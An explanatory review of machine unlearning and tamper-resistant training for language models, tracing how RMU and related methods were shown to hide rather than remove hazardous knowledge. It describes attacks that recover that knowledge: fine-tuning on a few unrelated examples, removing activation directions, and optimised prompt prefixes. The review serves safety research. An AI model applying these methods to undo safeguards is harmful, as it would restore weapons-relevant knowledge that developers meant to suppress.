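# How claims for unlearning and tamper-resistant training were narrowed after fine-tuning recovered the removed knowledge

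## What unlearning and tamper-resistant training promise

Machine unlearning is a family of methods that change a trained AI model so that it no longer shows some chosen knowledge but keeps its other abilities. Tamper-resistant training aims to keep a safeguard working after someone else modifies the model. Researchers first proposed unlearning for privacy and copyright, according to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), and later applied it to knowledge that might help someone make a biological weapon or attack a computer system. The dispute over both methods is largely about what their developers can justifiably claim, and it starts with how a language model stores knowledge.

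### Weights, activations and fine-tuning

A language model is a large network of simple arithmetic units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the total and passes the output to the next layer. The weights hold everything the model retains from training, and they stay fixed while people use it. Activations are the numbers that pass between layers while the model processes a text, so they differ from prompt to prompt. Someone who has a copy of the model can alter the weights or the activations.

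Training sets a model's weights by repeating one step. The developer feeds in text, measures how badly the model predicts it, calculates which direction of change in each weight would reduce the error, and moves all the weights slightly that way. Each step replaces the weights θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the error, ∇L(θ) is its slope with respect to each weight, and η sets the size of the move. The first, long training run repeats this over trillions of word fragments, or tokens. Fine-tuning applies the same rule to a finished model with a comparatively small dataset. A hospital adapting a model to its own paperwork and a person trying to undo a safeguard both use this rule, and the number of steps roughly measures how much work either has done.

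An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains why its developer cannot enforce a safeguard after release. Filters that screen prompts and answers sit outside the weights, so whoever runs the model can switch them off. Further training can reverse what earlier training put into the weights. The developer cannot see who uses a copy or for what, and cannot recall it. The paper gives the example of OpenAI, which reverted an April 2025 update of its closed model GPT-4o after outsiders found it excessively sycophantic, but had no such option for gpt-oss-120b, a model it released with open weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also notes that nobody can ensure that all existing copies receive a safety update.

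Not every attacker needs skill, either. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that one professional team can strip the safeguards from a model and publish the result for ordinary users to download.

### Refusal, unlearning and tamper resistance

The usual safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer fine-tunes the model to decline harmful requests. The knowledge remains in the weights, though, and a cleverly worded prompt (a "jailbreak") or further fine-tuning can get it out. Among the cases that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects, Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with fine-tuning that cost under $200 in computation, and Yang and colleagues got a similar result with roughly one hundred examples.

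Unlearning promises to go further by making the model unable to answer, even after a successful jailbreak. The developer changes the model's weights so that performance falls on a chosen forget set and stays the same on a retain set. RMU, the best-known such method, does this by disrupting the model's activations on hazardous text. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* described the ideal as a model that cannot show the unwanted behaviour even under extraction attacks, in novel situations such as a foreign language, or after "small amounts of fine-tuning". It added that actual methods often fall short. Many unlearning methods are themselves short fine-tuning runs, so another short run may restore the knowledge they suppress.

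Tamper-resistant training tries to address that problem. It starts from a model that already refuses or has undergone unlearning, and trains the safeguard to survive modification, usually by simulating attacks during training. In this literature, a tampering attack is any change to a model's weights or internal activations meant to undo a safeguard. A relearning attack is a tampering attack that fine-tunes an unlearned model until the suppressed knowledge returns.

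### What the attacker can reach

How much this matters depends on the attacker's access. An attacker who only has prompt access can send text and read the model's replies, while the developer controls everything else.

A fine-tuning service gives customers more access. The weights stay on the developer's machines, but customers upload their own data and receive a customised model. Zhan and colleagues removed GPT-4's protections this way, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that the weakness extends to any model whose developer offers fine-tuning, which includes most commercial ones. The developer can still inspect the data and close accounts. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proposed that the provider also apply unlearning after the customer's fine-tuning, immediately before serving the model.

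When the attacker has full access to the weights, the order reverses and the attacker moves last. Once the developer has finished, the attacker can train on anything, edit activations, combine methods and retry after each failure, with nobody watching. The only limit is the attack budget, meaning the steps, tokens, computation, data or money the attacker can use. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) includes such a limit in its assumptions. Its attacker has unrestricted access to the weights and reasonable computing limits, "such as fine-tuning for 1,000 to 5,000 steps", and will not spend a significant fraction of the original training cost, because an attacker with that much to spend could train a model without safeguards.

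A result obtained under one kind of access does not carry over to a stronger kind. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) argues that testing unlearning only with prompts is insufficient because it does not assess what has changed inside the model.

### How to read a WMDP score

Most of the evidence consists of scores on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark that Li and colleagues published in March 2024. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25%, and the useful number is how far a score is above that. GPT-4 scored 82.2% on the biology questions. Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, scored 63.7% on biology and 44.0% on cybersecurity, only 19 points above guessing.

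Small differences between scores near 25% mean little. A model guessing at random would score within about 2.4 points of 25% on the biology questions 95% of the time, and within about 4.2 points on the much shorter chemistry set. A score far below 25% would not indicate greater ignorance either, because a model needs information about the right answer to avoid it reliably.

The questions are deliberately a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Their writers targeted knowledge that is adjacent to the dangerous material, or a precursor or component of it, and removed whatever experts flagged as sensitive. Li and colleagues interpret a low score as a sign that a model likely lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse, but they caution that a model with a high score may still lack the reasoning to put the pieces together. The inference from a low score is the weaker of the two once an attacker has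 the weights. Scoring uses only which of the four answer letters the model ranks highest, and knowledge could remain in the weights without affecting that output.

Overwriting a model's weights with noise would bring its WMDP score down to 25%, but it would also destroy the model's other knowledge. Researchers therefore also report MMLU, a general exam across 57 subjects on which guessing also scores 25%, and look for a fall on WMDP with little or no fall on MMLU. When Li and colleagues tried an older unlearning method, selective synaptic dampening, on Zephyr-7B, the model's WMDP biology score fell from 63.7% to 50.2% and its MMLU score fell from 58.1% to 40.7%. The larger fall on MMLU shows that the method damaged the model's general knowledge more than it removed hazardous knowledge.

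### Removal, budget and cost

Developers can make three different claims based on such scores. The first is that the knowledge is no longer in the weights. The second is that the safeguard survives the tested attacks up to a stated budget. The third is that an attacker needs more resources than without the safeguard, though the attack may still succeed.

Here is an invented score sheet. The attacker fine-tunes each model on text that contains none of the answers to the WMDP questions.

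| Invented results | Ordinary model | Safeguarded model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, as released | 62% | 61% |
| WMDP, as released | 64% | 26% |
| WMDP after 100 steps of fine-tuning | 64% | 27% |
| WMDP after 1,000 steps | 64% | 44% |
| WMDP after 3,000 steps | 64% | 62% |

The bottom row contradicts any claim that the knowledge was gone, though a developer who stopped at the second row might make one. The attacker's text held no answers, so the 62% has to come from something still in the weights. If the text had contained the answers, the attacker might have taught the model afresh. A budget claim does hold for 100 steps of this kind of fine-tuning. The claim that the safeguard makes recovery harder also holds, even though the attack succeeded almost completely, because getting the knowledge from the safeguarded model took about 3,000 steps and getting it from the ordinary model took none.

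The claim that a safeguard makes removed knowledge harder to recover is true if recovery takes any extra effort, so it means very little without a number. Even then, 3,000 fine-tuning steps could be trivial or prohibitive depending on the model and the attacker. The number also favours the developer, because a test measures only the effort one attack took, and a better, untried attack may take less. The 3,000 steps are therefore an upper bound on the effort needed to break the safeguard, whereas the developer would like a lower bound.

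Most current writing makes only these weaker claims. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that practical techniques can at best make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) aims for models that are "more" tamper resistant, which treats tamper resistance as a matter of degree.

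### Cost language in 2022

*Self-Destructing Models: Increasing the Costs of Harmful Dual Uses of Foundation Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) already aimed to make harmful use harder, so the field did not start with removal and only later retreat to this goal. (A foundation model is a large pretrained model that others adapt to many tasks.) Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues assumed that weights would get out sooner or later, through open release or leaks, and they wanted a last layer of defence in the weights themselves.

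They called their proposal task blocking. The developer trains a model so that it stays useful for desired tasks, while adapting it to a harmful task costs so much that an adversary "would rather start from scratch". The price can rise in two ways. The attacker may need more data, or more computation. For data, they defined the advantage that the released model gives an attacker who has n examples of the harmful task:

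advantage(n) = best score from fine-tuning the released model on n examples − best score from fine-tuning a randomly initialised model on the same n examples

"Best" means the best result from any fine-tuning procedure the attacker has the resources to try. An ideal self-destructing model brings the advantage to zero or below, so the pretrained weights don't help with the harmful task. The definition also limits what the approach can achieve, since an attacker can always discard the weights and train from scratch. Two years later, Tamirisa and colleagues set the same limit by excluding attackers with resources close to those used for the original training.

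The training method, meta-learned adversarial censoring, simulates the attack. In each round, it fine-tunes a copy of the model on the harmful task for several steps, using attacker settings that are also tuned to work well. It measures the copy's performance, then updates the original weights so that the same fine-tuning would have produced a worse copy and the original does well on the desired task. On a two-way question, a model that always gives the wrong answer scores terribly, but an attacker can make it a perfect classifier by swapping the labels, so the method corrects for swapped labels before it scores the simulated attack.

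In a small experiment, Henderson and colleagues trained BERT-tiny, a very small language model, on professional biographies labeled with each subject's profession and gender. They wanted the model to keep its ability to identify profession but resist learning to identify gender. They replaced all pronouns with "they" and "their" because otherwise even a randomly initialized model learned the gender task to over 90% accuracy from ten examples, so pretraining gave an attacker hardly any advantage for the method to remove. After 50,000 rounds of training, they attacked the model by fine-tuning it, with 50 trials per search. They tuned the attack's settings on the full evaluation data, which favored the attacker.

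The blocked model predicted gender about as poorly as a randomly initialised one at every dataset size tested. An older method, which erases the information without simulating fine-tuning, made no apparent difference once the attacker had fine-tuned the model. Simulating 16 fine-tuning steps during training was enough to keep results near random against attackers who took up to 1,000 steps. The blocked model also maintained its performance at predicting professions, but the comparison favours it because the method trains directly on that task.

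This result is encouraging for a first attempt, but the test was far from one on a large language model with knowledge of virology. The developer must also specify the harmful task in advance and have data for it. Henderson and colleagues defined computation costs but did not measure them, and left both that and stronger attackers to future work. They warned against over-confidence and expected a back-and-forth in which adversaries learn to overcome some of the techniques.

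Some of their wording was less modest, however. They wrote that the method "aims to eliminate any useful information about the harmful task" from the weights, even after fine-tuning on that task, which comes close to claiming removal. The experiment shows only that the block held against ordinary fine-tuning in searches limited to 50 trials, on one task and one very small model.

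## RMU and the claim that hazardous knowledge was removed

In March 2024, Li and colleagues published the WMDP benchmark together with an unlearning method, which they first called CUT and later, in a simpler form, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). They wrote that it "removes hazardous knowledge while preserving general model capabilities", and called it robust because neither linear probes nor adversarial prompts could recover the knowledge. They made a stronger claim in their announcement through the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that convened the project, writing that existing safeguards only teach a model to suppress hazardous knowledge, whereas unlearning methods remove it "from the model altogether".

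Yet they reported in an appendix to the same paper that fine-tuning brings the knowledge back. They could hold both positions partly because of what RMU changes inside a model and what it leaves alone.

### How RMU works

RMU is a short fine-tuning run that scores a model on its activations at one chosen layer, whereas ordinary fine-tuning scores it on the words it predicts.

The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model and collects two bodies of text. For biology, the forget text consists of research papers that the question writers had drawn on. For cybersecurity, it consists of passages from the code-sharing site GitHub about offensive techniques. The retain text is Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The developer also picks a random direction u in the space of activations and keeps it fixed. Each training step then computes:

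forget loss = average of ‖new(x) − c·u‖² over the forget text

retain loss = average of ‖new(y) − old(y)‖² over the retain text

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

Here new(·) stands for the activations of the model in training and old(·) for those of the frozen copy. The squared double bars denote squared distance, c sets the length of the target vector, and α sets how much the retain text counts. Reducing the forget loss pushes the activations on hazardous text, such as text about enhancing a virus, towards the same large, meaningless vector. Reducing the retain loss keeps the activations on Wikipedia articles where they were. The later layers therefore work normally on most text, but on hazardous text they receive a strong, uninformative signal, and the model produces gibberish.

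The earlier version, CUT, tried to bring the model down to a novice's level. It compared the original model's activations on two prompts, one telling it that it was a novice at some hazardous topic and the other that it was an expert, and pushed along the difference. Further tests showed that the direction hardly mattered and that the effect came from the size of the activations, so Li and colleagues used a random direction instead and got the same performance. The project's code notes, which Ecosyste.ms mirrors, date the change to 23 April 2024. The change weakens the claim that the model has gone back to being a novice, because a novice would give a fluent wrong answer, while an RMU model often can't give an answer at all.

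Li and colleagues also found that they needed to update only the chosen layer and the two before it, which are layers 5 to 7 in Zephyr-7B. The weights in all other layers keep their original values, so whatever those layers contributed to answering a virology question is still there. In the revised paper, Li and colleagues drew the same inference and made a much weaker claim than "altogether", writing that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

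### What the scores and first tests supported

RMU worked well for lowering WMDP scores while largely preserving general ability. Li and colleagues applied it to three open-weight models, but only for biology and cybersecurity. They left out chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP chemistry (not a target) | MMLU |
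|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 45.8% → 45.8% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 58.6% → 55.4% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 55.2% → 54.7% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

The chemistry column is a useful control because chemistry scores would also have fallen if RMU had simply made the models worse at hard multiple-choice questions. But the biology scores are still 6 to 9 points above guessing, more than luck would explain on 1,273 questions. The difference could come from leftover knowledge or from clues in the wording of the options.

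RMU did some damage that the average MMLU score doesn't show. Zephyr-7B's score on MMLU's virology questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, and on computer security from 65.0% to 45.0%. These are introductory questions that RMU was not meant to suppress. Li and colleagues attributed the loss partly to the retain text, since Wikipedia articles give the method little indication of which virology to spare. They had collected general biology papers for this purpose but found that the method worked better with text very different from the forget text, "so as not to relearn the unlearned knowledge". Harmless text from a related subject was apparently enough to restore the knowledge during the unlearning run itself.

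One of the two tests behind the robustness claim used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict an answer directly from a model's activations. Li and colleagues trained probes at every layer on half of the WMDP questions and tested them on the other half. Because the probes did only slightly better than guessing, the researchers concluded that the method "does not merely mask or hide the information superficially".

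A probe's failure to find an answer doesn't show that the knowledge was removed. A probe can find an answer only if the model has computed it while processing the question. According to *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, the correct answer becomes readable at layer 19 in the original Zephyr-7B, which is long after the layers that RMU edits. If noise enters at layer 7, the later layers may never compute the answer, and a probe would find nothing even though the weights that normally compute it are untouched.

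The other test used GCG, an automated search for a string of characters that makes a model comply with a request. GCG jailbroke the ordinary Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps, while the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours on one high-end chip. But Li and colleagues tried this on two prompts, one from biology and one from cybersecurity, and called the experiment qualitative. It is evidence that the unlearned model resists one standard jailbreak, but it hardly shows that the model would resist adversarial prompts in general.

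### What Li and colleagues conceded about fine-tuning

Li and colleagues also applied the original version of the method to Mistral-7B, the base model for Zephyr-7B, and then fine-tuned it on the cybersecurity forget text until the error stopped falling. Its WMDP cybersecurity score recovered. They concluded that the method does not reduce the risk from open-weight models and asked others to work on preventing relearning. Tamirisa and colleagues later did so, using RMU as one of their baselines. In the limitations section, Li and colleagues wrote that malicious actors can "trivially" put unlearned information back into a model whose weights are public.

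The Center for AI Safety also listed recovery through fine-tuning as a limitation of CUT for a wider audience, in the AI Safety Newsletter's *Measuring and Reducing Hazardous Knowledge in LLMs*, and drew the same conclusion about open-weight models. Its announcement of the benchmark, which used the word "altogether", did not include this warning.

The original release already included the fine-tuning test, so later critics did not force this concession. The switch from CUT to RMU also came months before the attacks that made RMU's weakness widely known. The problem was emphasis, because the opening pages would lead a reader to think the knowledge had been removed, while the appendix supports a much narrower claim.

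The experiment in the appendix also did not show whether the knowledge had survived unlearning, because the forget text covers the same subjects as the test questions. Unlearning could have removed the model's knowledge of cybersecurity, and fine-tuning on the forget text could then have taught it again.

### Recovery from ten unrelated examples

Jakub Łucki and colleagues designed their attacks to settle that point. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, from September 2024, they proposed that unlearning has failed if someone can recover significant accuracy without changing the weights, or by changing them with data that has little or nothing to do with the suppressed knowledge.

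They attacked the RMU version of Zephyr-7B published by the Center for AI Safety. For comparison, they trained two more versions of the model. One used negative preference optimisation (NPO), an unlearning method that makes unwanted answers less probable. The other used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of refusal training, on the same hazardous topics. The original Zephyr-7B scored 64.4% on WMDP biology in their set-up.

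| WMDP biology score after each attack | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 retain-set examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Fine-tuning on 5 forget-set examples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Removing directions from the activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Deleting a small share of the weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Adding an optimised prefix to the prompt | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
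| Reading answers off intermediate layers | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |

The ten-example result is the most telling. The examples came from the retain set, which by construction excludes the forget set, and they restored about 92% of what RMU had taken off the score. Ten texts on other matters can't teach a model the answers to several hundred questions about pathogens. With 1,000 such examples, all three models recovered fully. General ability barely suffered, since the loss on MMLU after ten examples was under two points. (Deeb and Roger approached the same ambiguity with held-out facts.)

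Removing directions requires no training. Unlearning shifts a layer's activations, treated as points in space, in a fairly consistent direction. Łucki and colleagues cancelled this shift while the model was running and recovered the entire original score. Andy Arditi and Bilal Chughtai had used a simpler form of the attack in a July 2024 forum post, where they argued that RMU's unlearning is mostly shallow. Łucki and colleagues report that this simpler attack, which removes a single direction throughout the network, brought the score to 54.2%.

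The stronger version of the attack compares the unlearned model with the original. The attack did not change the unlearned model's weights, so the answers had to be in them already. Anyone who has the original model has no need for this attack, but Łucki and colleagues also developed a version that works without the original.

The prefix result bears directly on the March claim about adversarial prompts. Łucki and colleagues adapted GCG to RMU by searching for prefixes to the question that keep the model from detecting the subject, and so prevent the noise. They optimised on six questions and found prefixes that worked across the benchmark. They also warned that ordinary GCG works poorly when activations are noisy, so its failure against a method like RMU can be mistaken for robustness. The earlier seven-hour failure may therefore be due as much to the attack as to the defence.

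A model can rank the right answer letter highest and still be unable to hold a conversation. Some prefixes restored fluent answers, but these were often wrong and overconfident, and the highest-scoring prefixes did not necessarily restore fluency. The 53.9% score shows that the knowledge survived, but it overstates how much usable help someone would have got from the model.

RMU held up well only against attempts to read answers off the intermediate layers, which agrees with the original probe results. After every other attack in the table, it had a higher hazardous-knowledge score than the refusal-trained model. This weakens the case for RMU, which was promoted on the grounds that refusal training merely hides knowledge. The comparison isn't quite even, because before any attack the refusal-trained model had lost more than eight points on MMLU and RMU had lost only one. NPO resisted most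 attacks best, but it had also lost six points on MMLU, so some of its resistance may reflect a generally weaker model.

Łucki and colleagues concluded that current unlearning methods largely obscure hazardous knowledge rather than erase it, and they questioned whether these methods have practical benefits over refusal training. The first conclusion is hard to dispute for RMU on Zephyr-7B. It is less certain how far the numbers apply to other models, since they come from one small model and mostly from the biology questions. The cybersecurity scores had less room to drop, so those results were noisier.

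### The defence that RMU was meant for closed models

A reasonable defense of RMU is that these attacks rely on the wrong threat model. Li and colleagues wrote mainly about closed models, where the provider applies unlearning after any fine-tuning by a customer. The customer can't access the activations or fine-tune the model after unlearning.

Li and colleagues never claimed that RMU would protect open-weight models, so the ten-example attack does not prove them wrong about those models. One of the main diagrams in their paper shows unlearning as the provider's last step before serving the model. The appendix on fine-tuning and the limitations section both describe closed models as the focus of the work. Łucki and colleagues themselves noted that RMU assumed an attacker with no access to the model's internals.

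But the reply only supports using RMU as a safeguard for closed models. The claim that RMU removes knowledge is about what the weights contain, which doesn't depend on who holds them. Li and colleagues themselves raised the possibility that a model might "possess more knowledge than is revealed" in its outputs, and they ran the probes to rule it out. Since they looked inside the model to support the claim, they can't reasonably object when others look inside to test it.

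The RMU paper did not limit its claims entirely to closed models. It suggested that unlearning might also reduce risk if pretrained models were cleaned before release, so that later versions would not unintentionally retain hazardous knowledge. This claim concerns accidents more than attacks, but if ten harmless examples undo RMU, a hospital that fine-tunes a cleaned model on its own biology papers could unintentionally restore the knowledge.

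The prefix attack is also closer to the test that RMU's developers ran themselves. Their GCG search used the model's internals, and Łucki and colleagues did the same with a better search. The attack removes most of the evidence that a closed RMU model is hard to break, but it doesn't show that such a model is easy to break, because a customer who sees only the model's replies would find such a prefix much harder to construct.

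The largest gap is that Li and colleagues reported no test of the sequence they recommended. They attacked models after unlearning, but did not apply RMU to a model that a hostile customer had already fine-tuned and measure how much hazardous knowledge was left. That sequence would probably work to some degree, because RMU takes only a few hundred updates and the models they started from had already been fine-tuned in other ways. But their results don't settle whether RMU also suppresses what the customer's data has added, or how much of the customer's legitimate work it ruins.

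By the strict standard in the field, unlearning should produce a model that nobody can tell apart from one trained without the forget data. RMU misses that standard even without an attack, because the model responds to a subject such as a virus with gibberish, which a model that had never read about it would not do. In practice, RMU trains a model to recognise certain subjects and disrupt its own processing when they come up. This is stronger than a refusal, because a user who talks the model out of refusing still gets nothing useful, but a prefix can defeat the recognition it depends on. "Circuit breaker", the name that Zou and colleagues gave to a related method in 2024, seems a better term than "unlearning". RMU counts as unlearning only if the word means that a model no longer shows the knowledge in ordinary use.

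### Reapplying the update after fine-tuning

In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026) presented a more recent method, K-FADE ("K-FAC for Distribution Erasure"), and tested it against the problem posed by the fine-tuning service. Despite the name, they describe their main aim as output suppression, meaning that the model becomes less likely to produce text like the forget set. They state that they offer no formal guarantees about the quality of the unlearning.

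K-FADE works on the weights as a whole. The simplest way to unlearn is to reverse ordinary training and move each weight in the direction that increases the error on the forget set. This tends to wreck other abilities, because some of those moves also change the model's behaviour on everything else. K-FADE corrects for that with the step

new θ = θ + η·G⁻¹∇L(θ)

where L is the error on the forget set and η is the step size, as before. G is a matrix that records how strongly each small change in the weights, alone or together with others, would alter the model's outputs on the retain set. For a small change δ, the disturbance to those outputs is roughly ½δᵀGδ. Multiplying by the inverse of G shrinks the moves that would disturb the retain set and keeps the ones that would not.

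Suppose a model has only two weights, and moving either by one unit raises the forget error by one. Moving the second disturbs the retain set 100 times as much as moving the first, so G has 1 and 100 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. An ordinary step moves both weights equally. The corrected step moves the first by 1 and the second by 0.01, which raises the forget error by 1.01 with a disturbance of about 0.5. An ordinary step with the same disturbance would move each weight by only 0.1 and raise the forget error by 0.2, about a fifth as much.

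G is too large to compute directly because it has a row and a column for every weight, or about 49 quintillion entries for a model with seven billion weights. An existing technique called K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) makes the calculation feasible by approximating G from much smaller matrices. K-FADE then takes only a few steps.

McKinney and colleagues report strong suppression on WMDP, while the model kept its performance on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of conversational quality. They also used ToFU, a benchmark in which a model learns facts about invented authors and then has to forget some of them. Because the authors are invented, researchers can train a second model without those facts for comparison. A single K-FADE step came closer to that second model and preserved more usefulness than earlier methods did. K-FADE also generally altered the model's outputs on ordinary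 instructions less than other methods did.

McKinney and colleagues found that fine-tuning on various datasets still weakens the suppression. K-FADE produces a fixed change to the weights, so they propose that a provider save this change and add it again after a customer fine-tunes the model. This takes far less compute than repeating the unlearning run for each customer. They found that the saved update often worked on the fine-tuned model, and that it consistently worked better than saved updates from other methods.

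Li and colleagues proposed this sequence in 2024, and it now has experimental support and is affordable for a commercial service. However, a defence that works often but not always is a weak safeguard against weapons, and a provider would still have to test each customised model after adding the update. The defence also depends on someone adding the update, and a person who has downloaded the weights can fine-tune the suppression away and leave the update out.

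## Whether fine-tuning recovers old knowledge or teaches new knowledge

When Li and colleagues fine-tuned an unlearned model on the forget text itself, the model may have learned the material again rather than recovered what it knew before. Any developer who claims to have removed knowledge can raise the same objection to such a test, since even a perfect unlearning method can't stop a model from relearning a subject.

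The objection also applies to other early tests. In one test, *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) took a model that Eldan and Russinovich had trained to forget the Harry Potter novels and fine-tuned it on the first three books. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) objected in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* that those books directly answer some of the test questions, such as who Harry's friends are.

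Łucki and colleagues avoided teaching the model the suppressed knowledge by fine-tuning it on ten unrelated examples, but an attack that small can fail even if the model still has the knowledge. A larger attack needs training data that resembles the suppressed knowledge without containing the answers.

### Testing on held-out facts

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, obtain such data by splitting the removed facts into two parts. They start from a strict definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949, and imagine two worlds that differ only in the answer. A developer trains a model in each world and then unlearns the fact. If the unlearning worked, nobody could tell from the finished weights which world a model came from. In symbols:

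I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Here θ is the trained weights, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and Y is the correct answer. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The definition covers only facts that nobody could work out from general knowledge.

This quantity is impractical to compute for a large model, so Deeb and Roger approximate it with an attack. The developer unlearns a set of independent facts. The attacker fine-tunes the unlearned model on a random portion of them, T, and the model is then tested only on the remaining facts, V. Training on T can't teach the model V, because the facts in T don't help it guess those in V. But it can undo a general tendency to withhold such answers. The developer applied the same unlearning to both parts, so the answers in V should come back too if they are still in the weights.

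Suppose a developer unlearns 1,000 unrelated facts and the attacker trains on 800 of them. These are invented scores on the other 200, asked as four-option questions:

| Invented results on the 200 held-out facts | Before retraining | After retraining on the other 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80% | 82% |
| Unlearned model that still holds the facts | 26% | 76% |
| Unlearned model that has lost the facts | 26% | 27% |
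| Model that never knew the facts | 25% | 27% |

The two unlearned models look identical until the attack. Scores on the 800 training facts would not separate them, because every model could learn those. Deeb and Roger summarise the held-out result as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy on V after retraining ÷ original model's accuracy on V after the same retraining

The recovery rate is 76/82 (93%) for the model that still holds the facts and 27/82 (33%) for the model that has lost them. The second rate is above zero because lucky guesses count as recoveries, so a recovery rate makes an attack look somewhat more successful than it was.

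### What Deeb and Roger recovered

The main experiments used Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing in each run. One dataset asked for the years of major twentieth-century events. Another sorted MMLU into ten categories with little in common, so that the attacker could retrain the model on four categories and test it on a fifth. A third was a reduced version of WMDP, and the last paired random names with random birth years. The model had learned the facts in the first three datasets during its original training, but it had to learn the birth years through fine-tuning.

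Deeb and Roger tested RMU, gradient difference, and training the model on false statements built from the wrong answer options. Gradient difference raises the model's error on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. They made the model unlearn the facts as plain text but retrained and tested it with multiple-choice questions, so that a method could not pass by suppressing the facts in only one format. They also chose settings that reduced the model's accuracy on the retain set by at most 5%.

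The recovery rate for facts from the original training was at least 88% with every unlearning method. In the invented example, a rate of 88% would correspond to a score of 72%, or about 82% of the way from ignorance back to the original model's score. The held-out score on the historical dates was still high after retraining even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so heavily that retain accuracy fell to 25%. The attack also restored most of the lost accuracy in the Zephyr-7B model that Li and colleagues had released.

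They used the birthdays to check the test. A model that had never seen any of them reached at most 31.2% after retraining, so the training taught it little about the held-out dates. They also built a model in which they knew the facts survived. They taught it the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it scored 98%, and then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the second half. Accuracy fell to 35% on the unlearned birthdays and was 82% on the others. Retraining raised accuracy on the unlearned birthdays to 83%.

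But on ordinary unlearned models, the attack mostly failed to recover the birthdays. The recovery rate was high after RMU but below 35% after the other two methods, which is close to guessing if the original model knew nearly every date. An earlier version of the paper reported successful recovery for these models, but its dataset listed a few names twice with different birthdays. A reviewer's question led Deeb and Roger to the mistake, and correcting it changed the result.

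So some methods may really remove facts that a model recently learned through fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, and they warn that tests on such facts can make a method look more robust than it is. The warning also applies to ToFU, one of the benchmarks used for K-FADE, because models learn about its fictional authors through fine-tuning.

A high recovery rate on independent facts contradicts the claim that unlearning removed them. A low rate does not show that the facts were removed, because a method could hide each one in a different part of the network, where fine-tuning on other facts would not recover it. The test also provides little evidence about skills such as programming, which are hard to split into independent pieces.

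By Deeb and Roger's definition, unlearning has failed even if it leaves only a gap that a little related training can fill, as long as the shape of the gap determines the right answers. In that case, the weights still contain information about those answers. Deeb and Roger accept that safety may not require full removal, but they ask developers to state whether a method aims to remove information or to make it harder to access.

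### Relearning from public text

In June 2024, Hu and colleagues had tried a version of this idea in which the attacker has only loosely related material. They fine-tuned a Llama 2 model until it had memorised an excerpt from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*, and then unlearned the excerpt. After unlearning, the model was much worse at completing an 80-word passage when given the first half. They then fine-tuned it on general facts about Harry, Ron and Hermione, written by GPT-4 and containing no text from the excerpt. Across 15 passages, the model's continuations moved much closer to the original, and some reproduced it word for word.

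Fine-tuning a model on a character's date of birth can't teach it J. K. Rowling's sentences, so they must have remained in the weights. This is unusually clear evidence that the text was not removed, although the model had memorised it only shortly before.

Hu and colleagues fine-tuned an unlearned model on Harry Potter text from which they had removed every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger". When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the model answered "Emily" before the fine-tuning and "Hermione Granger" after it. This fine-tuning attack succeeded more than 70% of the time against light unlearning and less often against heavier unlearning.

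A toy experiment suggests why this works. Hu and colleagues had a model memorise lists of first names in which "Anthony Mark" recurred, and then unlearned the lists until the model never produced that pair. When they fine-tuned it on lists that stopped at "Anthony", the model produced "Mark" again. After the longest relearning run, the pair returned in every trial if it had occurred seven times in the original lists, in 23% of trials if three times, and never if once. Common unlearning methods make each word less likely but leave the association between the words in place. The random birthdays may have stayed lost because they have no connection to one another, but neither study tested this.

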